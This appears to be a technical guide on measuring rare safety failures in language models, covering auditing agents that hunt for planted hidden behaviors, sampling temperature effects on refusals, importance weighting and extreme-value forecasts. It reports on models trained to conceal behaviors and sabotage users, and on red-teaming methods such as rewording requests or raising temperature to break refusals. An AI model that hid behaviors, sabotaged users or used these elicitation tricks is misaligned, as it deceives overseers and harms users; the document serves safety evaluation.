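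In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), one agent built a test for a behavior that researchers specified, and the test distinguished models with and without the behavior in 88 percent of runs. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors. Another agent held hundreds of conversations without knowing which behaviors the researchers had planted. It found seven of the ten, though a person had to review the conversations. With only ten behaviors, finding seven is compatible with a true discovery rate of about 35 to 93 percent.

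*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviors and to deny it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Planted behavior identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
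| Conversations from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Starting the target model's reply for it, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Raw text for the target model to continue, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |

The varied prompts improved results considerably, but the advantage largely disappeared for the models hardest to audit. Part of the improvement came from automation, because investigators often failed to use the simpler tools when they had to write the prompts themselves.

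The Petri result shows how the choice of scenarios affects which failures a test finds. Investigators with Petri's conversations detected a model's tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. The researchers attribute Petri's limited effectiveness to its default scenarios, which mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Investigators also relied too much on Petri's conversations and explored less on their own.

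A test can miss a behavior even when its items cover it. One planted behavior was enthusiasm that grew over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described it directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. For replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish having enough data from having a method sensitive enough to find the misbehavior. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone exposed only one of three models that were openly trying to sabotage their users, while an audit with a human in the loop identified all three. To tell poor coverage from poor detection, a tester can first check whether the behavior appears anywhere in the conversations, then whether the judge noticed it.

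The planted behavior may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models with prompts designed to trigger their behaviors. Only seven passed, which required showing the behavior more than half the time and clearly more often than an unaltered model. This check suits tests of rare failures, because a behavior can be reliable once triggered even if its trigger is rare.

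Planted behaviors may differ from flaws that arise naturally, so testers can also hold out real failures. Suppose a permit office has records of 40 past mistakes. The tester shows the generator 20 of them and checks how many of the other 20 have a matching scenario in the finished set. If 12 do, the set covers about 60 percent of such mistakes, with a margin of error of more than 20 points. The records probably overrepresent mistakes that were easy to notice.

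New incidents provide the same kind of check without planning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Those incidents were good evidence about the old tests' coverage, but they can't serve as held-out cases for the new ones.

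## The tested model's own sampling settings

A target model may answer the same item safely a thousand times and unsafely once. A test can therefore miss a rare failure because nobody generated the item that triggers it, or because the target model seldom gives the unsafe reply. Better item generation helps only with the first problem. The chance of finding a rare reply depends on the target model's temperature and truncation settings, and on how many replies the tester samples.

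### The failure probability of an item

An item's *failure probability*, the chance that one sampled reply is unsafe, is the sum of the probabilities of all unsafe replies:

f(x) = sum over all replies y of p(y | x) × h(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target model gives reply y to item x, and h(y) is 1 if the reply is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The target model's settings change p, so they also change f.

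Suppose a target model should refuse to finalize a permit. At a temperature of 1, it begins its reply with "I can't" 99 percent of the time and with "Sure" 1 percent of the time, and "Sure" always leads to an improper closeout. The failure probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 3.6 percent at 1.4. Under greedy decoding or a top-p of 0.95 it is zero, so sampling more replies at those settings would never reveal the failure.

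Real refusals also depend heavily on the first few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2.0, 43 percent of its replies to refused requests diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal opening.

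If an item has failure probability f, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among n independent ones is 1 − (1 − f)^n:

| Failure probability | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Sampling more replies per item can't make up for items missing from the test set. In the earlier permit-office example, model A failed only on requests with a contradictory summary, which were about one in a thousand, and its overall failure rate was 4 in 10,000. Suppose model C has the same overall rate but is equally likely to fail on any request. A tester who samples 100 replies to each of 100 representative items has a 98 percent chance of seeing model C fail, but only about a 10 percent chance of seeing model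 A fail, because a set that size usually contains no contradictory summary. With one reply to each of 10,000 different items, the chance is 98 percent for both models.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one reply per request. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak wording designed to get around safety training. Each of five target models answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful.

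| Target model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed the models' ranking. At first, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had answered more of them harmfully.

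The right-hand column shows how many requests have some risk of drawing a harmful answer, but not how large that risk is, so the 74 percent is not a failure rate. A request that always draws a harmful answer is certain to be counted, but one that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries still has a 63 percent chance of being counted.

Sampling 10,000 answers to each request also gives the judge 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a target model that never failed would appear to fail on 63 percent of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge raised at most about two false alarms per 100,000 of that model's answers, assuming false alarms were equally likely on all of them. The judge may have erred more often on models that refuse in a different style.

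*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found more successful attacks as the number of replies per prompt grew. Much of the increase came from going from a small number of replies to a moderate one, and the paper concludes that moderate sampling often reveals most of the harmful behavior that matters in practice. Whether it does depends on how many people use the model. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, a sample of fifty will almost never include one, but users who send the request a million times will get about 100.

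### Importance weighting

When failures are rare, finding one by sampling the target model directly takes many replies. If each reply has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, 500 replies have a 95 percent chance of containing no failures. *Importance weighting* avoids this by sampling from another model that fails more often and counting each failure as less than one.

Suppose the target model gives a certain unsafe reply with probability 0.0001, and the sampling model gives it with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 replies from the sampling model will be this one. The sampling model gives it 2,000 times as often as the target model, so each occurrence should count as 1/2,000 of a failure. The 100 occurrences then add up to 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 replies gives 0.0001, the target model's probability.

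In general, if s(y | x) is the probability of a reply under the sampling model, the estimate from n sampled replies is:

f(x) ≈ (1/n) × sum over the sampled replies of [p(y | x) / s(y | x)] × h(y)

The expected value is correct because the sampling model produces each reply with probability s, and dividing by s cancels that probability. This requires the sampling model to give a nonzero probability to every unsafe reply that the target model could give. If it gives one of them zero probability, the estimate leaves that reply out and will be too low without any warning. Truncating the sampling model can cause this problem by removing words that the target model can still use.

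A sampling probability just above zero satisfies the rule but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose the target model can fail in two ways. It closes the permit openly with a probability of 0.00008, and it falsifies the record first with a probability of 0.00002. The sampling model does the first 20 percent of the time but the second only once in 100,000 replies. A set of 500 replies will almost always miss the falsified record and give an estimate of about 0.00008, a fifth below the true value of 0.0001. In about one set in 200, the falsified record will appear, and its weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about 0.004, or 40 times the true value.

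*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The problem gets worse with longer replies, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5 percent at each of 100 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 130.

### How well the weights work

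Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the target model made more likely to fail. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Weighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

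They compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 direct samples per request, which are themselves imprecise for rare failures. If a request produces 10 harmful answers in 10,000 samples, its true failure probability could plausibly be from 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, direct sampling finds only one harmful answer on average. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. It therefore supports the method for moderately rare failures but can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 answers one request harmfully.

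Yang and colleagues tested a different weighting method on events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from a small model typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 percent of repeated runs. So weighting can work for extremely rare events, at least in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Whether it works as well for safety failures is harder to know, because a fallible judge must identify them and their true probabilities are not independently known.

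Angell and colleagues' method did worse when Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate, and the average of five estimates was off by 31 to 129 percent in three categories of harmful request. But the retest probably did not show the method at its best. The sampling model is meant to give harmful answers more often than the target model, and in two of these categories it gave them less often (2.34 versus 2.59 percent in one, 1.88 versus 3.79 percent in the other).

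The alternative method in the retest draws every token from the target model. It starts many replies to one item, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies replies in the rare groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from the common groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 5 of 500 unfinished replies together carry 1 percent of the weight, it can replace them with 100 copies that carry 0.01 percent each. The estimate is the sum of the unsafe replies' final weights.

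Errors in the same three categories fell to between 14 and 26 percent. But failures in two of those categories were common enough that 1,024 direct samples would probably have done at least as well. In a test where failures were much rarer, about one in 80,000 stories, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling.

The alternative's clearer advantage is that its replies remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues first counted only highly toxic stories as failures, then lowered the threshold without sampling again. At the lowest threshold, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58 percent too low, while three of the four versions of the alternative were within about 2 percent. A sampling model built around the old failures seldom produces the newly counted failures, and an ideal model of this kind would give them zero probability.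 A tester who saves weighted replies from the permit office should therefore sample again if the developer decides that a misleading summary also counts as unsafe.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, and one request's failure probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent (see the filtering section). In the other models for which they print results, the worst rewording raised the same request's failure probability from about one in eight million to 28 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.02 percent to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

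Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the difference. The researchers therefore checked 100 requests by sampling each target model directly, with 100 replies to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Target model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
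| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is clearly real, although some rewordings also made the request milder. In one printed example, the reworded request no longer says that the user wants to "trick" a store into a refund. In another, beating up a neighbor becomes physically confronting him. A target model may reasonably treat a milder request differently, so not all of the change comes from wording alone.

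If a test set has one wording per item, sampling more replies gives a more precise estimate for that wording but no information about other wordings. Suppose each of 300 requests has one dangerous phrasing among 26 equally common ones, as in the earlier example. A set with one random phrasing per request will include the dangerous one for about 12 requests. The average failure rate will be roughly right, but the other 288 or so requests will look safe even though they are just as risky in real use. A developer who fixed only the 12 that failed would leave about 96 percent of the dangerous phrasings unfixed.

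### How stable refusals are

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often random sampling changes a model's decision to refuse. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, five times at each. A judge labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. The next table counts label changes among the five replies at a single temperature:

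| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes were between refusing and helping partially. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose 20 replies got mixed labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, probably because it is less clear whether a model should refuse them.

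At a temperature of 0, small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can still alter the text, and Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6 percent of requests. The judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which all five replies were identical, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at this temperature came from the judge alone.

Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, and more at high temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, a single reply matched the most common label among five replies 90.3 percent of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 94.8 percent of the time. Matching the most common label is a suitable standard for testing typical behavior, but the wrong one for rare failures. A request that draws four refusals and one harmful answer counts as refused, although its failure probability may be about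 20 percent. If a request fails 1 percent of the time, five replies have only a 5 percent chance of including a failure.

### When gibberish looks like safety

Although refusals became less stable at higher temperatures, Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0 percent, at a temperature of 1.0. This may be because some replies were too incoherent to help with the harmful request, but Larsen did not measure coherence.

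A target model that writes only gibberish would get a perfect score on most safety tests. Howard and colleagues measured how often replies degenerate at higher temperatures. At Llama 3.1 8B's default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5 percent of replies as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97 percent at 2.0.

Less extreme cases are easier to miss. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, all replies are coherent and 10 percent are harmful. At 1.5, 70 percent are gibberish and 15 percent of the rest are harmful. The measured failure rate falls to 4.5 percent, even though coherent replies are harmful more often. A test that counts everything except a refusal as a failure can instead overstate the failure rate, because the judge may not recognize gibberish as a refusal. Testers should therefore report the share of incoherent replies and a separate failure rate for the coherent ones.

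Howard and colleagues excluded incoherent replies and switched Llama 3.1 to a truncation rule that kept its text readable. They looked at the requests that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding. When sampled ten times at a temperature of 1.0, between 3 and 17 percent of these requests got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal, compared with 15 to 38 percent at 2.0. Not every such reply was harmful, since the models had also refused some harmless requests. Still, the results show that raising the temperature weakens refusals when the text stays readable.

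Temperature also changed which model held to its refusals best, from Llama 3.1 8B at 1.0 to Gemma 4 12B at 2.0. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found more harmful answers at higher temperatures in two reasoning models trained for safety, with a sharp rise above 0.8 on one set of jailbreaks. Looser top-p and top-k settings had a milder effect.

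### Which settings for which purpose

To estimate how often a model fails in real use, a tester needs to run it with its deployment settings, including its system prompt, temperature and truncation. Qwen2.5 ships with a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, but Larsen turned truncation off, so some of the replies in that experiment may be impossible under the default settings. If users can change the settings, the tester needs to average over the settings they choose. If 5 percent of users run a model at a temperature where it fails 3 percent of the time, and it fails 0.1 percent of the time for everyone else, the overall failure rate is about 0.25 percent, and about 60 percent of the failures come from that 5 percent of users.

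When new items are easy to produce, sampling one reply to each of many items gives the best estimate of an average failure rate. Several replies per item are worthwhile when items are scarce or when the tester needs to know which ones are dangerous. The tester needs about 3/f replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure on an item with failure probability f, which is about 300 replies if f is 1 percent and 30,000 if f is 0.01 percent. Reports should give the number of replies per item, because the share of items with at least one failure rises as that number grows.

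Greedy decoding is a quick way to check whether an update has changed a model's most likely answer. A temperature above the deployment setting can help testers find failures, but they then have to check whether each failure can still occur in deployment and how often. In principle, they can do this with importance weighting, using the target model at the higher temperature as the sampling model, although the weights may vary too widely in long replies.

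Outside testers can seldom use importance weighting on commercial models, because it needs the probability of every token, and Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the target model's parameters. Without these, testers can only sample more replies. Weighting is also harder in conversations with a simulated user. The user's probabilities cancel out if the same simulator talks to both models, but the weight still multiplies across all of the target model's turns. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case but tested only single replies from models without extended reasoning, so it is unclear how well weighting would work for an agent that handles a permit over many steps.

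## From a generated test set to an estimate of rare failures

After a target model answers a set of generated items, the tester has to use the number of failures to estimate how often the model fails. If failures are rare, that number is often zero.

### What zero failures can show

If a target model fails on a random item with probability p, it passes n independent items with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

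95 percent upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 items without a failure, the bound is 0.03 percent. One failure would raise it to about 0.047 percent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that 100,000 conversations have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a behavior that occurs in about 0.003 percent of them.

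The bound assumes that the items are independent and that the judge catches every unsafe reply. Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size, and a judge that misses 10% of unsafe replies raises the bound by about 11%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a developer says that an update has halved a failure rate of 1 percent, and the new model passes all 520 items in a test. That result is about 14 times as likely if the claim is true as if nothing has changed. If the old rate was 0.1 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely. If the old rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 items would be less than twice as likely.

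Kaur also points out that a failure rate depends on the sampling protocol as well as the model. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to the distribution from which the test items were drawn, and a generator's settings can make the bound badly wrong for real use.

### Ten thousand scenarios at four settings

In the workplace example, the generator sets 1 percent of its scenarios in a prison and the rest in a hospital, a bank or a school. Suppose real use has the same proportions, and the target model fails in 10 percent of prison scenarios and never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is then 0.1 percent. A tester generates 10,000 scenarios and samples one reply to each.

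| Generator settings | Expected prison scenarios | Expected failures | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 83% |
| T = 1.4 | 285 | 28.5 | practically 0 |

With top-p at 0.95, the tester sees no failures and reports an upper bound of 0.03 percent, less than a third of the true rate. The bound is correct for hospitals, banks and schools, but the test includes no prisons. Generating 100,000 scenarios would make the error worse by lowering the bound to 0.003 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the tester reports the same false bound about 83 percent of the time.

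At a temperature of 1.4, the unweighted failure rate is 0.285 percent, nearly three times the true rate, but the tester can correct it. The generator writes prison scenarios 2.85 times as often as it would at a temperature of 1, so each failure should count as 1/2.85, or 0.35. The 28.5 failures then add up to 10, and dividing by the 10,000 scenarios gives the true rate of 0.1 percent. This estimate is also more precise. Its standard error is 0.019 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for ordinary sampling, which would need 28,500 scenarios to match it.

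Weighting helps much less at 0.5. Each failure would count as 54, so the estimate would be zero 83 percent of the time and at least 0.54 percent otherwise, although its average would be the correct 0.1 percent.

### When weighting recovers the rate

This is importance weighting applied to items instead of replies. Let g(x) be the probability of item x under the unmodified generator, and q(x) its probability under the settings used. The result is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one:

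estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over the n items of [g(x) / q(x)] × result

As with replies, the tester needs the probability of every token under both settings, and truncation must not have ruled out any item on which the target model could fail. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning face the same condition, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives two remedies. The trainer can record which tokens truncation removed and exclude the same tokens when computing the other probability, or can sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Only sampling without truncation would help in the workplace example, because the truncated generator writes no prison scenarios, even if recording the removed tokens makes its probabilities accurate.

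Long items cause a different problem. In the example, the temperature changed only the choice of workplace. If the tester writes the whole item at 1.4, every token affects the weight, which becomes as unstable as it does for long replies. Suppose that each item involves many independent choices with the same four probabilities as the workplaces, and that failures are unrelated to them. The weighted result is then only as precise as one from far fewer ordinary items:

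| Choices per item | What 10,000 weighted items are worth |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3,430 items |
| 50 | 690 items |
| 100 | 48 items |
| 200 | less than one item |

A tester can avoid most of this loss by raising the temperature only for the choice of workplace and keeping it at 1 for the rest, because all the other ratios are then 1. Angell and colleagues use a similar method for replies. They can sample the first few tokens from the altered model that fails more often, then switch to the target model.

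Another common remedy is to cap large weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that capping stabilizes training but adds some bias. In a safety test, this bias makes failures look rarer. If the tester in the example sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and capped weights at 10, the average estimate would fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.02 percent.

Drawing half the items from the unmodified generator is safer. The tester then weights each item by g(x) divided by the average of g(x) and q(x). That average is always at least half of g(x), so no weight can exceed 2.

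The estimate also needs weights to correct for filtering. If a judge rejects every odd scenario, weighting can't correct for the loss because none are left to weight. But if the tester accepts a random tenth of the rejected drafts and counts each one ten times, the weighted set has the same mix of scenarios as the drafts did before filtering.

A tester can also use a trained generator to estimate the failure rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method can be used this way if the tester can compute the ratios. In the earlier permit example, the generator trained with a β of 0.2 raised the failure rate from 5.9 to 18.8 percent, and weighting would recover the original 5.9 percent. At a β of 0.01, almost every scenario involves a forged signature. A set of 1,000 items then has about a 42 percent chance of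 containing only forged-signature scenarios, and in that case the weighted estimate would be only about 0.25 percent.

Even perfect weights restore only the mix of items that the unmodified generator would have written. They recovered the true rate in the workplace example because that mix was assumed to match real use.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested several estimation methods on events whose true probabilities they could measure. They fed three very small language models random strings, with each token drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as one based on Python code. The methods had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion strings for each model and distribution. They selected tokens that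 were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times.

Each estimation method could run a model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the rare token. Two methods searched for strings that produced the token and weighted the results. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal or output values and extended it to the rare event. The search methods were the most accurate, but they depend on finding strings that produce the token. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, it would be infeasible to find an input that gave a chosen output, even though that output's probability would be easy to work out.

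Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens, the search methods often find no example and return an estimate of zero. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten passes each step, an event that requires nine steps has a probability of one in a billion. The method moves through possible internal states of the model instead of texts, so it does not need the probability of each input.

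The newer method often outperformed the best earlier method of that kind when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method tended to overestimate and could do better when underestimates counted much more, so a tester who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might prefer the earlier method.

These experiments are far from a realistic safety test because the inputs were mostly meaningless and the event was a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to write the inputs, which would make the setup much more like a test with generated items.

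### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A test can contain useful information about rare failures even if every sampled reply was safe. One item may have a failure probability of one in a million and another of one in a hundred. Jones and colleagues used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures in sets up to several hundred times larger than the ones they tested.

Their generator was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing. They asked it for questions that might lead a model to reveal how to make or handle one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each substance, they drew 100,000 questions independently at a temperature of 1. They then removed questions that contained a key word from the answer, to imitate an attacker who does not know it.

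For most of the experiments, an item's failure probability was the probability that the target model would give one particular harmful answer. The researchers could compute this in a single pass, without sampling. They converted each failure probability f into a score:

score = −ln(−ln f)

The score rises with f. It is −2.22 for a failure probability of 0.01 percent, −1.53 for 1 percent and 0.37 for 50 percent. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many kinds of distribution the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of items above a given score falls in a nearly straight line:

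ln(share of items above the score) ≈ a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test set. To forecast the highest score among n items, they found the score that one item in n should exceed:

forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this back gives a failure probability of exp(−exp(−forecast score)). For example, suppose the fitted line implies that one item in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.1 percent. The same line gives these forecasts:

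| Number of items | Forecast of the highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the small set, which assumes that −ln f is log-normally distributed. An error of one order of magnitude means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

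| | Line through ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, highest failure probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of questions above a threshold | 0.8 orders of magnitude | 3.7 orders of magnitude |

The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of that average, because 72 percent were within a factor of ten. Errors shrank when the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 questions.

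In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, they forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, and the line again did better than the log-normal forecast.

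The forecasts can also help a tester divide a budget between generators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might write more effective questions than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the tester could afford many more questions from Haiku. In the experiment, Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. The researchers forecast which model would find the question with the highest failure probability for the same money. They were right in 63 percent of 223 comparisons, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more common winner. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

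### How generator settings would change the forecast

Jones and colleagues generated all their questions for the substances at a temperature of 1, so we can only infer how other generator settings would affect the forecast. Those effects could be large, because only ten items determine the line.

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 workplace scenarios, and the failure probabilities are around 10 percent in prisons and tiny elsewhere. At a temperature of 1, about ten scenarios take place in a prison, and they supply nearly all of the ten highest scores. With top-p at 0.95, all ten come from hospitals, banks and schools, so the line does not reflect the risk in prisons. At a temperature of 1.4, about 28 scenarios take place in a prison, and they supply all ten. The line then places the highest score at one in 1,000, although its frequency would be about one in 2,850 under ordinary sampling. The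 tester could correct this by adding up the scenarios' weights instead of counting ranks, but the same limits on weighting would apply.

| Change to the generator or filter | Likely effect on the ten highest scores | Likely error in a forecast for unmodified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | Rare situations mostly missing | Too low |
| Truncation | Some rare situations impossible | Too low at any sample size |
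| Higher temperature | Rare situations too common | Too high without weights |
| Strict quality filter or best-of-n | Odd items missing | Too low if odd items fail more often |
| Many versions of each scenario | One scenario may supply all ten | Unpredictable |
| Training the generator on failures | High scores too common | Too high |

Sampling too few replies per item also distorts the line. Suppose 1,000 items all have a failure probability of 0.1 percent, and the tester samples 100 replies to each. About 90 items will have one failure, and four or five will have two or more. The ten highest estimates will therefore be 1 or 2 percent, which is 10 to 20 times too high.

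Angell and colleagues address this by estimating each item's failure probability with importance weighting. They estimated failure probabilities for a random 30 percent of 7,725 reworded harmful requests and used these to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The remaining set was only a little over twice as large as the sample, and different wordings of the same request could land in both.

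### Kinds of item that the test set lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error in the straight-line forecast into three parts. The first comes from random noise in the highest scores, which makes the fitted line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. This may help explain why only 34 percent of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The second occurs if the true pattern is curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third occurs if the larger set contains a rare, risky kind of item that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low, as with the missing prisons.

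The forecast was too low on real prompts for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. They took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one set of prompts, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

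They then trained models to make the forecast more accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training on many such sets reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, with agents that had to avoid traps in a grid, the error fell by a factor of 14, though training the agents only to perform better reduced it by about as much.

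A model trained to fit a forecast can do so by becoming less safe. The researchers' safeguard blocks training signals that would raise an item's risk, and with it the risk fell sharply. When they left it out and always used the same split between test and larger set, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11 to over 50 percent. The method also needs large training sets that include the rare attacks, so it does not help a developer who has no examples of them.

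### Two pools of items

A tester can keep two pools of items, because no single set is good for both measuring failure rates and discovering new failures. The plain pool is for measuring rates. The tester generates each of its items in a separate request, using a fixed set of prompts, a temperature of 1 and no truncation. The target model answers each item once at its deployment settings. The tester chooses the size of this pool from the 3/n bound, so ruling out a failure rate of 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 items without a failure. The tester labels broken items but keeps them in the pool, so that readers can see the failure rate with and without them.

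Testers can build the wide pool with anything that might reveal a failure, such as several generators, long topic lists, higher temperatures or a trained attacker. Its raw failure rate is little guide to the rate in real use, but each failure gives the tester something to look for in the plain pool. For example, if forged signatures cause failures in the wide pool, the tester can count how many plain items involve them. If none of 30,000 do, the plain pool provides almost no evidence about that risk, even if the model passes every item.

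Finding no failures in a wide pool can also be strong evidence that a model is acceptably safe. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search finds a failure 90 percent of the time if the model is unsafe and 10 percent of the time if it is acceptably safe. One search that finds nothing is then as strong evidence of acceptable safety as about 4,400 clean items would be that the failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Testers rarely know how often a search would succeed, but they can estimate it by planting failures in a model.

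Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, so an agent with real tools should be tested on the wide pool only in an isolated environment.

The tester should also keep the rejected drafts from both pools, with their scores, to check whether the filter hid failures. A later tester with a better judge can then rescore them.

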